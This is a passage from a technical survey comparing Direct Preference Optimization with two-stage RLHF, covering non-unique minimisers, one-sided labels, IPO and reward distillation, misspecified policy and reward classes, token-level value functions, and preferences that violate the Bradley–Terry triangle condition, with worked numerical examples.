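More comparisons of A with B cannot help to choose between these rows. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem geometrically. Two unknown probabilities satisfy only one constraint, so the solutions form a line. Here the line runs from (0.38, 0.62) towards the origin, where both compared responses have almost no probability. The solution becomes unique if people sometimes compare C with the others. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO minimiser is unique when the sampling distribution and the reference policy both give every response positive probability.

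*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an earlier counterexample. The reference policy assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) to three responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The DPO loss is then $\log\big(1+(\pi(y_2)/\pi(y_1))^\beta\big)$. It is zero whenever $\pi(y_2)=0$, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises it. Two-stage RLHF can't produce this policy, because putting any probability on $y_3$ makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies two-stage RLHF can reach are a proper subset of the DPO minimisers.

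This example combines a response that was never compared with a one-sided label, and the word "proper" applies only because the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero. If that probability were positive, an unbounded reward model could give the response any reward, so two-stage RLHF could also approach (0.1, 0, 0.9). The example with A, B and C shows the effect of missing comparisons alone.

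Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response that was missing from the preference comparisons, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of the missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

### Labels that all favour one response

Suppose $y_1$ wins all $m$ of its recorded comparisons with $y_2$. If $h$ is the implicit reward gap, the pair adds $m\log(1+e^{-h})$ to the total loss, which keeps falling as $h$ grows. The policy's log ratio has to move by $h/\beta$, which also grows without bound for any $\beta > 0$. The probability of $y_2$ therefore goes to zero however strong the intended KL penalty is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens easily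 with finite data even when people disagree. If the true win rate is 80%, three labels all favour the better response about half the time, and a single label is always one-sided. Hu and colleagues show that for datasets with only two responses and one label per prompt, the DPO minimisers do not depend on the reference policy.

Azar and colleagues tested this on three responses with a uniform reference policy and one comparison per pair. Response $a$ beat $b$ and $c$, and $b$ beat $c$. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on $a$ at every $\beta$ they tried. They think the opposite case, a response with no recorded win, is much more common in real data, because with many responses and few labels, some responses will appear once and lose.

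The fit diverges when the responses split into two groups and one group wins every comparison between them, because raising the winning group's rewards together always lowers the loss. One-sided pairs do not always produce such a split. If $c$ had beaten $a$, the three labels would form a cycle, and the minimiser would be the reference policy, which gives all three responses the same implicit reward.

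An unbounded reward MLE diverges on exactly the same datasets as DPO. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, one unlucky comparison makes the gap fitted by the reward MLE infinite. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the reward loss has a minimiser, even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. When the loss has no minimiser, two-stage RLHF has no advantage over DPO in principle.

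Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit one-sided labels in practice because developers regularise them, and that this protects the policy. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first. If reward training stops at a reward gap of 3 and $\beta=1$, the KL-optimal policy gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%, whereas DPO trained to convergence on the same label gives them 100% and 0%. Two-stage RLHF therefore does better here because its reward model does not fully minimise its own loss.

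### A squared loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which changes the objective. Instead of a Bradley–Terry reward, the policy maximises the probability that its response beats one drawn from the sampling distribution, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. The loss is

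$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The target $1/(2\beta)$ comes from counting each pair twice, once as (winner, loser) with target $1/\beta$ and once as (loser, winner) with target 0. The average of the two squared errors equals the squared distance from $1/(2\beta)$, up to an additive constant.

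If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.51 at $\beta=10$, 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.993 at $\beta=0.1$. DPO gives it probability 1 in every case, whereas under IPO $\beta$ again controls how close the policy stays to the reference.

The drawback of IPO is that it does not recover the optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model, even when the data are good. With two responses and a win probability of $p$, IPO moves the log ratio by $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, while the optimal policy moves it by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}\,/\,\beta$. For a reward gap of 1, IPO moves it by $0.23/\beta$ and the optimal policy by $1/\beta$. More comparisons do not remove this difference. When the rewards are nearly equal, IPO behaves like DPO with a penalty four times as strong.

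IPO does not solve the problem of missing comparisons. Its uniqueness theorem assumes that the sampling distribution covers the same responses as the reference policy. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of them never sampled, where IPO has infinitely many minimisers for the same reason as DPO.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out another odd effect of the squared loss, which is that evidence for one response over another can reduce the gap between them. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, with a uniform reference policy. IPO sets the log-ratio gap between $a$ and $c$ to $1/\beta$. Adding a comparison in which $a$ beats $c$ shrinks that gap to $2/(3\beta)$, because every pair has the same target and a gap above the target counts as an error.

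### Minimisers that drop the winners

The DPO loss permits much worse policies when labels are one-sided and comparisons are also missing. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset where each response appears in only one pair, each pair has one label, and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that a policy reaches the global minimum, in the limit, if it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response some positive probability, however it distributes probability among the winning responses and any responses outside the dataset.

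With 10,000 such pairs, a policy could give each winner a probability of $10^{-12}$, each loser zero, and gibberish the remaining 99.999999%, and still have a DPO loss of exactly zero. Fisch and colleagues note that $\beta$ can slow convergence to such a policy but cannot change the limit. They consider the setting more realistic than it looks, because most pairs have one or a few labels and a policy has billions of parameters.

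Their remedy puts a reward model back without reinforcement learning. A developer first fits a reward $\hat r$ to the comparisons, then trains the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the fitted ones:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb E\left[\Big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\Big)^2\right].$$

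The minimiser is the optimal policy if $\hat r$ is the true reward, the reference policy gives every response positive probability, and the training pairs cover all responses. The proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. The pairs need no human labels, so a developer can generate as many as the budget allows, including pairs with responses that nobody compared.

Distillation handles one-sided labels as long as the reward model's outputs stay finite, so it relies on the same regularised reward fit as two-stage RLHF. For uncompared responses, it replaces an undetermined probability with one based on the reward model's extrapolation, which may be wrong. If the developer reuses only the original pairs, the freedom described in the lemma remains.

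Fisch and colleagues therefore add a pessimistic version, which trains against a set of plausible rewards and includes a small multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, and it becomes infinite if the policy drops any response that the reference policy can produce. Added to the DPO loss in the A–B example, a vanishingly small amount of it picks out one minimiser, in which C keeps its reference probability of 0.2. (The ordinary KL penalty in HyPO, the hybrid method of Song and colleagues, would pick 0.22.)

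According to the theorem behind the pessimistic version, the best policy against the worst reward in the set is the KL-optimal policy for one of the rewards in it. This is true if the set is convex, but can fail otherwise. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and two candidate rewards, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the best worst-case policy is the reference policy, which is KL-optimal for neither reward.

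In summarisation experiments, Fisch and colleagues varied how often the longer summary won in the training data, while the reward they used for evaluation tended to favour longer summaries. Distilled policies beat both DPO and IPO when longer summaries won half the time or less. Adding the swapped KL term to DPO without distillation did not improve on the distillation methods. On an ordinary helpfulness dataset the gain was small, with a policy distilled from several reward models winning 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and losing 46.9%.

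### Which minimiser training reaches

A bad minimiser does harm only if training gets near it. Suppose the policy is a softmax over separate scores for each response. Each gradient step on a comparison then raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the A–B example, training from the reference policy lowers A's score and raises B's by 0.5 each. C's probability ends at 0.2004, close to where it started, although any value between 0 and 1 would minimise the loss.

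Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for one gradient step, assuming that an update to one response does not affect others. They state the result for the probability of an uncompared response, but with a softmax only the score stays exactly the same, and the probability shifts slightly. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, use a similar argument against Xu and colleagues. They show that a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability throughout training, so DPO trained by gradient descent from the reference policy would never reach (0.1, 0, 0.9), even though that policy is still a minimiser.

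Ma and colleagues also hid some prompt–response pairs from training in a test with 20 prompts and 20 responses. DPO's reward was 4.28 with nothing hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden, so it did not decline steadily. They suspect the problem is serious only in extreme synthetic cases.

Early stopping limits the damage from one-sided labels. With separate scores and a learning rate of 0.01, the log ratio of a one-sided pair moves by about 10 in a million steps at $\beta=1$, and by about 53 at $\beta=0.1$. So $\beta$ affects a run that stops early, even though it does not affect the limit. But the right time to stop depends on the true reward gap, which a single label is not enough to determine. At $\beta=1$, training passes the correct log ratio after about 140 steps if the gap is 1, and after about 1,100 if it is 3.

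Early stopping also weakens the theoretical case for DPO. Hu and colleagues prove that when early stopping, weight decay or limited capacity restricts the policy, the DPO minimiser can differ from the policy that maximises the penalised reward. In a simulation, they added the same weight-decay term to both objectives and found that the two solutions agreed without the term but moved apart as its weight grew. DPO may still work well under such restrictions, but the equivalence theorem no longer applies.

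The effect of shared parameters is harder to assess, because they can move training towards a bad minimiser as well as away from one. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words policy, which draws each word independently from the same distribution. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "movie", "was", "great" and "awful", all equally likely at first, and "the movie was great" beats "the movie was awful". The sentences differ in one word, so training raises the score of "great", lowers that of "awful" and leaves the rest unchanged. The winner's probability rises from 0.0016 to 0.0022, then falls. By the time the winner is 400 times as likely as the loser, its probability is 0.00007, and "great great great great" has a probability of 0.57. If the pair had many labels reflecting a true reward gap of 1, training at $\beta=1$ would have stopped near the peak of the winner's probability.

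Language models are far more flexible than this, but an update on one response can still change the probabilities of others. Kim and colleagues found that a gradient step on a single pair raised the winner's probability, lowered the loser's and barely changed those of unrelated responses, as their theorem predicts. It also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the winner. After a step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the winners had become less likely.

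*Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise reports that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and concludes that DPO moves probability to responses outside the data. But for long responses, nearly all the probability lies outside the dataset from the start, so this fall is weak evidence about whether the model's typical answers got worse. Some decline is also unavoidable because, as *MaPPO* (2025) recounts, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the reference policy is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative as soon as the policy changes.

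Which responses gain probability matters more. *MaPPO* describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most responses to the one the model already favoured. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) has a similar theorem, which shows that when the preferred response loses probability, the gain may go to other responses that people did not prefer, especially those that were likely before training.

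## Counterexamples and sample-size gaps from limited policy classes

DPO can fail even with unlimited, clean Bradley–Terry labels for every pair of responses, because a network cannot represent every policy. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so the optimal policy usually lies outside the class that training can reach. Two-stage RLHF is restricted to the same class, but it maximises penalised value within that class, whereas DPO fits the policy whose implicit rewards best match the labels.

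### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe what DPO converges to in this situation. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that $i$ wins, and let $p_{ij}(\theta)$ be the probability implied by the policy. With unlimited labels, DPO minimises

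$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(\theta)\big),$$

where each term is the divergence between two coin tosses. This holds because the expected log loss on a pair is this divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the policy.

The rewards that the policy class can express form a surface, and DPO projects the true reward onto it. If the true reward lies on the surface, the distance is zero whatever the weights. This is why the three-response example had the same minimiser even when 99% of comparisons were between A and B. If the true reward lies off the surface, some reward gaps must be wrong, and the weights determine which ones.

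Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that have true rewards (1, 2, 0), a uniform reference policy and a policy with a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta\ \propto\ (e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1).$$

Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta(\theta,-\theta,0)$. No value of $\theta$ reproduces the true rewards, because the class cannot raise responses 1 and 2 together. With $\beta=1$, the outcome depends on which pairs people compare:

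| Comparisons | θ | Policy | Expected reward | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Almost all 1 with 3 | 1 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Almost all 1 with 2 | −0.5 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Almost all 2 with 3 | −2 | (0.02, 0.87, 0.12) | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Equal shares | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 | 1.11 |
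| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | (0.09, 0.66, 0.25) | 1.42 | 1.15 |

In the second row, the labels show that response 1 is better than response 3 by 1, which the policy can match only with $\theta=1$. This also puts response 2 below response 3 by 1, when response 2 is actually better by 2. The probability of response 2, the best response, falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and the policy ends up worse than the reference policy it started from. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward cannot end up worse than the reference policy, because it can always choose that policy.

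If the other two pairs are equally common, expected reward falls once comparisons of 1 with 3 make up more than about 65% of the data, so the imbalance need not be extreme. This happens even when every pair has as many labels as we like, so missing comparisons are not the cause.

Gopalan and colleagues correctly conclude that all-policy coverage is not sufficient for DPO, since no policy in this class makes any response more than three times as likely as the reference policy does. This is consistent with the bound from Song and colleagues, which also requires the fitted gaps to be accurate on pairs drawn from the reference policy. If the reference policy were uniform, the shares would be equal and DPO would improve on it.

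How often this problem affects large models is harder to say. A network with billions of parameters can usually fit every label in a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs, so one-sided labels are then a bigger problem than the shape of the policy class. The projection argument applies most directly when developers train only a few parameters, for example by freezing most layers.

### Where DPO and the penalised value disagree

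The gradients of the two objectives show what DPO does differently. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, let $\Delta^*$ be the true reward gap, $\Delta_\theta$ the implicit gap, and $g$ the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities. Shi and colleagues derive formulas equivalent to

$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[g\,(\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta)\big],$$

$$-\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\mu}\big[g\,(\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_\theta))\big],$$

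where $\mu$ is the distribution of the compared pairs. If the class contains the optimal policy, both gradients vanish there. Otherwise they generally vanish at different policies, for two reasons. The value depends on errors over the policy's own responses, while DPO sees errors over the compared pairs. DPO also passes every gap through the logistic function, which flattens large gaps.

Both differences are small if the pairs come from the reference policy, $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to it, and the reward gaps are small. The logistic function is then almost linear, and DPO approximately finds the best policy in the class.

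With large reward gaps, DPO can lower expected reward even on balanced data. Suppose the rewards are (12, 0, 2), the reference policy is uniform and the policy class is $\pi_\theta\propto(e^{\theta},1,e^{3\theta})$. Raising $\theta$ shifts probability towards the third response, which is much worse than the first. Win probabilities are nearly the same for a reward gap of 10 as for a gap of 5, so they only weakly reflect how much reward this shift loses. With each pair equally common in the data and $\beta=1$, DPO settles at $\theta\approx0.19$, and expected reward falls from 4.67 to 4.54.

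Shi and colleagues show that DPO's suboptimality is at most the largest error in any implicit reward gap, so it is small if all the gaps are nearly right. In the example where comparisons of 1 with 3 dominate, the largest error is 3 and the actual suboptimality, relative to the best policy of any kind, is 0.73.

### Auxiliary variables that absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It relies on the fact that many different rewards lead two-stage RLHF to the same policy when the policy class is limited. Let $\theta_0$ be the reference parameters and $s(x,y)$ the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at $\theta_0$. For large $\beta$, the best policy in the class is approximately

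$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac1\beta F^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*(x,y)\,s(x,y)\big],$$

where $F$ is the average of $ss^\top$ under the reference policy. (If $F$ is not invertible, a pseudoinverse replaces $F^{-1}$.) The reward enters this formula only through its average product with $s$. Adding a function $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward therefore changes nothing if

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,s(x,y)\big]=0.$$

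AuxDPO gives each response its own auxiliary variable $\delta(x,y)$, adds it to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss, and optimises $\theta$ and $\delta$ together subject to this constraint. The implicit reward of the best policy in the class plus some allowed $\delta$ closely approximates the true reward, so training can match all the true gaps at once and the shares no longer matter.

In the example with rewards (1, 2, 0), the constraint is $\delta_1=\delta_2$. Setting $\beta\theta=-0.5$ and $\delta=(1.5,1.5,0)$ reproduces the rewards exactly. AuxDPO therefore gives $\theta=-0.5/\beta$ for any mixture of comparisons that links all three responses. At $\beta=10$ this is −0.050, close to the best value of −0.053. At $\beta=1$ it is −0.5, half the best value of −1.0, because the approximation assumes the policy stays near the reference.

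The theorem guarantees that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the AuxDPO minimiser is within order $\varepsilon$ of the best parameters once $\beta$ is large enough. This guarantee is weak as worded, because at large $\beta$ the best parameters, the DPO minimiser and the reference parameters all lie within order $1/\beta$ of one another, so plain DPO satisfies it too. The argument behind the theorem supports the stronger claim that the scaled shift $\beta(\theta-\theta_0)$ approaches its correct value. In the example that value is −0.5, whereas DPO's scaled shift can be as high as 1. However, there is little to gain at large $\beta$. At $\beta=10$, the best policy in the class improves the penalised value by less than 0.01.

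The theory also fits the practical algorithm poorly. A dataset of $n$ pairs has $2n$ auxiliary variables, and the constraint has $d$ equations, one for each trainable parameter. Gopalan and colleagues expect $n$ to be much smaller than $d$. The gradients of the $2n$ responses are then usually linearly independent, so the only exact solution is $\delta=0$, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. The theorem doesn't cover their version for large models, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on each batch and deliberately keeps $\delta$ away from zero.

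### Four combinations of reward class and policy class

In two-stage RLHF, the reward class can also be misspecified. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO in all four cases, with the policy class and the reward class each either well specified or misspecified. They assume unlimited labels on pairs from the reference policy and exact optimisation of every objective.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class omits it |
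|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is optimal; RLHF can be worse |
| **Policy class omits it** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can be worse | Either can win |

One example, used in two ways, proves both strict gaps. It has three responses with rewards (1, 1, 0), and the third response's features are the average of the other two responses' features. Any score that is linear in these features places the third response midway between the other two, so it cannot rank both good responses above the bad one. The reference policy is uniform, and the values below are for $\beta=0.1$.

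Suppose first that the policy must use linear scores, while the reward model can be any function. Two-stage RLHF learns the true rewards, then gives nearly all its probability to one of the two good responses, for a penalised value of 0.89. DPO returns the reference policy, with a value of 0.67, because the two good responses are tied in the labels and the evidence that each beats the bad one pushes the single free parameter equally in opposite directions.

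When the reward must be linear and the policy can be any distribution, the reward MLE scores all three responses equally for the same reason as before, so RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO reaches the optimal policy, which has a value of 0.96.

RLHF wins in the first version only if the reward difference between good and bad responses exceeds $3\beta$. Otherwise, the reference policy is already the best one in the class. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser finds the global maximum. By symmetry, the gradient of the penalised value is zero at the reference policy, so reinforcement learning would need some random variation to move away from it.

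When only the policy class is limited, DPO can still do worse than RLHF even with fresh comparisons. Shi and colleagues raise the good rewards to 12, set $\beta=1$ and prevent the policy from making one good response more than $e^4$ times as likely as the other. Two-stage RLHF then reaches a value of 9.9, while online DPO stays at the reference policy, with a value of 8.0. This happens even with their sampler, which normally makes DPO's gradient resemble that of the penalised value. The gradients no longer resemble each other here because the true reward gap between good and bad responses is 12, and the policy class cannot express a gap above 2.

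### When both classes are limited

Two-stage RLHF and DPO return the same policy whenever the reward class and the implicit rewards of the policy class are identical. Shi and colleagues credit this equivalence to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) and extend it to misspecified classes.

Online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and RLHF, as it does when the rewards in the last example are changed to (24, 12, 0) and the reward model is restricted to the same linear scores as the policy. Offline DPO and RLHF both fit pairs drawn from the uniform reference policy, trading off errors across them, and reach a value of 15.6. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so as the first response becomes more common, comparisons that involve it gain weight and raise its probability further. The policy reaches the edge of the policy class, with a value of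 20.3.

The advantage comes from the new labels, not from the absence of a reward model. If two-stage RLHF refitted its reward on the same new pairs, the two methods would again agree.

When one class is strictly larger than the other, Shi and colleagues construct some examples in which RLHF does better and others in which DPO does. Some of these are artificial. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which scores one of two equally good responses 0.2 higher than the other. RLHF does better (0.73 against 0.67) because the function breaks the tie that leaves DPO at the reference policy. In another, every policy in the class makes one good response at least $e^{20}$ times as likely as the other, and DPO beats RLHF by about five millionths.

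Shi and colleagues conclude that, in general, the method with the better reward model, explicit or implicit, gets the better policy. The single-function example shows that "better" cannot mean a better fit to the labels, because that function was available to DPO, but minimising the DPO loss gave a constant reward, which fits the labels better.

### Equal estimates in the linear bandit

In the simplest model, neither RLHF nor DPO has an advantage with a finite number of comparisons. Suppose the reward is $\beta\langle\theta,\psi(y)\rangle$ for known features $\psi$, and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\langle\theta,\psi(y)\rangle$. DPO's implicit reward gap between two responses then equals the explicit one for every $\theta$, so both methods get the same $\hat\theta$ from any dataset.

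Published bounds can nevertheless look different. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study linear rewards and log-linear policies, and measure performance by true reward without a penalty. Both methods then have a bias that no amount of data removes, because the penalised optimum does not maximise unpenalised reward. With $d_R$ reward parameters and $d_P$ policy parameters, the statistical errors are of order

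$$\sqrt{d_R/n}\ \text{ for RLHF},\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

DPO's term shrinks faster with $n$ but starts higher when $\beta$ is small. If the reward and policy each have 4,096 parameters and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's term, ignoring constants, becomes smaller than RLHF's at about 410,000 comparisons. If the reward needs only 400 parameters, the crossover moves to about 4.2 million.

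These rates favour RLHF when the reward is simpler than the policy and data are limited. They are weaker evidence for RLHF when both methods use the same features, because exact maximum likelihood then gives both the same policy and any difference between the bounds comes from the analysis. For misspecified classes, Nika and colleagues add an error term to each bound. RLHF's term measures how far the best available reward is from the true one, and DPO's measures how far the best available policy is from the ideal one.

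### Why a token-level policy must learn a value function

A language model chooses one token at a time, which makes the policy harder to represent than the reward. Shi and colleagues write the optimal next-token probabilities as

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\exp\big(q^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})/\beta\big).$$

For the final token, $q^*$ is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token, it is a soft average over everything that could follow:

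$$q^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\exp\big(q^*(s\mid y_{\le t})/\beta\big).$$

The derivation works backwards from the end of the response. The total probability of a first token under the optimal policy is the sum over all its continuations, each weighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. The model therefore has to account for the quality of those continuations before writing any of them. In reinforcement learning, a function that predicts future reward in this way is called a value function.

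Suppose the reference policy starts a response with opening A or opening B, each with probability 50%. After A, 1% of the endings it samples have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. After B, the reward is always 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, $q^*$ is 0.54 for A and 0.5 for B, so the optimal policy picks A 60% of the time. If only 0.1% of the endings sampled after A have reward 1, $q^*$ for A drops to 0.31 and the optimal policy picks A 13% of the time.

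A reward model that scores finished responses is equally correct in both cases because the rewards are the same. A DPO policy has to learn different first-token probabilities because its target depends on both the reward and the reference policy's probabilities. Shi and colleagues see this as a reason developers can use a small reward model with a large policy. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

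Two-stage RLHF must train a policy with the same token-level structure, so it still has to solve the harder problem. But DPO has to infer the value function from human labels, while RLHF can estimate it from responses that the model generates and the reward model scores. Generating and scoring these responses takes computing time but no further human judgement.

The scored responses contain no new information about what people want, because the reward model learned only from the original labels. Swamy and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, hypothesise that a reward model could still help because, for many tasks, verifying an answer is easier than generating one. If the true reward is simple, fitting a simple reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class. DPO would lose nothing if it could search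 the same narrow set, because the two methods agree when their classes match, but that set is hard to describe in terms of network weights.

### A two-token task with a sparse reward

Shi and colleagues construct a task where this advantage can be proved. A response consists of a token $a$ followed by a token $b$, and its reward is

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,\langle u,\psi(a)\rangle+\beta\,\psi_1(a,b).$$

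Only $k$ of the $d$ entries of the vector $u$ are nonzero. The first feature of the pair is $\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+\langle v,\psi(a)\rangle$, where most entries of $v$ are nonzero. Both learners already know the correct weights for the second token.

A reward model receives $\psi_1(a,b)$ as an input, so its score already includes the term $\langle v,\psi(a)\rangle$ and it only has to learn the sparse vector $u$. A policy also uses $\psi_1(a,b)$ to choose the second token, but $\langle v,\psi(a)\rangle$ is the same for every $b$, so it cancels when the policy normalises its probabilities. The first-token weights must supply the missing term, so DPO has to learn $u+v$, which is not sparse even though $u$ is.

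The theorem measures the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps over the compared pairs:

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward fit with at most $k$ nonzero weights | $k\log d\,/\,n$ |
| Reward fit with an $\ell_1$ penalty | $\sqrt{k\log d\,/\,n}$ |
| DPO by maximum likelihood | $d/n$ |

A matching lower bound shows that no estimator of the DPO weights can do better than order $d/n$ in the worst case, once $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$. With $d=4{,}096$ and $k=10$, the sparse reward fit needs about 49 times fewer comparisons than DPO, ignoring constants. Real rewards may be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a fine-tuned reward model can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights nonzero, which would reduce the factor to between 1.6 and 2.9.

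The estimator with the best rate is also hard to compute, because it must search over all sets of $k$ features. The $\ell_1$ version, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, is practical but has a slower rate. With $k$ equal to 5% of 4,096 features, its bound is better than DPO's only below about 10,000 comparisons, while the lower bound for DPO applies only above roughly 140 million comparisons. So in the range where DPO's error is proven to be at least order $d/n$, the theory does not show that the practical reward estimator does better.

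The comparison also gives the reward model more information than DPO. The vector $v$ is part of the feature map, so it is available to the reward model, but the lower bound for DPO treats it as unknown. A DPO learner that used $v$ from the features could search for weights that differ from $v$ in only $k$ places. The proof uses this kind of estimator for the reward model, and it would also give DPO the rate $k\log d/n$. The theorem therefore shows what DPO loses by ignoring structure in the reward, but it does not rule out direct methods that use that structure.

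Shi and colleagues extend the result from reward error to suboptimality. The sparse reward fit gives a policy with suboptimality of at most order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, while DPO's can be of order $d^2/n$. Because the DPO bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, the bounds separate the methods only over a limited range of sample sizes. For $d=4{,}096$ and $k=10$, this range is about 140 million to 830 million comparisons. With $k$ at 5% of $d$, there is no such range. The lower bound for DPO is also unusually pessimistic, because its proof lets the vocabulary and the reference policy depend on the learner's error.

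Every response in the training data for this task repeats its first token, and the theorems do not extend directly to three or more tokens. However, the cancellation behind them occurs in any autoregressive model. The part of the reward already determined by earlier tokens drops out of the probabilities of later tokens, so it has to be reflected in the probabilities of the earlier ones.

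## Preferences that no reward function can represent

Two-stage RLHF and DPO both assume that people's choices come from a single reward. If the choices don't, no reward reproduces the labels under the Bradley–Terry model, and both methods can fail even with unlimited labels on every pair and a network that can represent any policy.

### The triangle condition

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, express this problem through the log-odds of people's choices. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $p$, let $f^*(y_1,y_2)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is the reward gap, and reward gaps cancel around a loop. Any three responses to a prompt must therefore satisfy

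$$f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)=0.$$

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every three responses, then for any fixed response $y_0$, the reward $r(y)=f^*(y,y_0)$ reproduces all the choices.

Suppose response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1, each 70% of the time. Each log-odds is 0.85, so they sum to 2.54 around the cycle, whereas differences in reward would sum to zero. If the three pairs are equally common, the best reward is constant, because the loss is convex and the problem treats the three responses alike. This reward predicts 50% for every pair, and its average loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$. A predictor that takes both responses as input can output 70% and reach a loss of 0.611.

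RLHF and DPO both return the reference policy here, whatever it is. If the reference policy gives response 1 with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, always answering with response 3 would win 64% of comparisons against it, even though the constant reward scores all the responses equally.

Preferences can also violate the condition without forming a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C 84% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 70%. The preferences still rank A above B and B above C, but the best-fitting reward function predicts 64% for each of those pairs and 76% for A against C, so it is wrong for every pair. The excess loss is 0.008, compared with 0.082 for the cycle.

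A violation is visible only if people have compared all three pairs of A, B and C. If they have compared only A–B and B–C, some reward function will fit the win rates, whatever they are. Most language datasets have few comparisons per prompt, so it is hard to tell how badly they violate the condition. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the violation from data to future work.

### Bounds on the excess loss

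Their measure of the violation is the triangle-curl $\mathcal I$, the average squared value of the sum above over three independently drawn responses. For a class of reward functions, the lowest achievable excess loss satisfies

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I\ \le\ \text{excess loss}\ \le\ A+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I.$$

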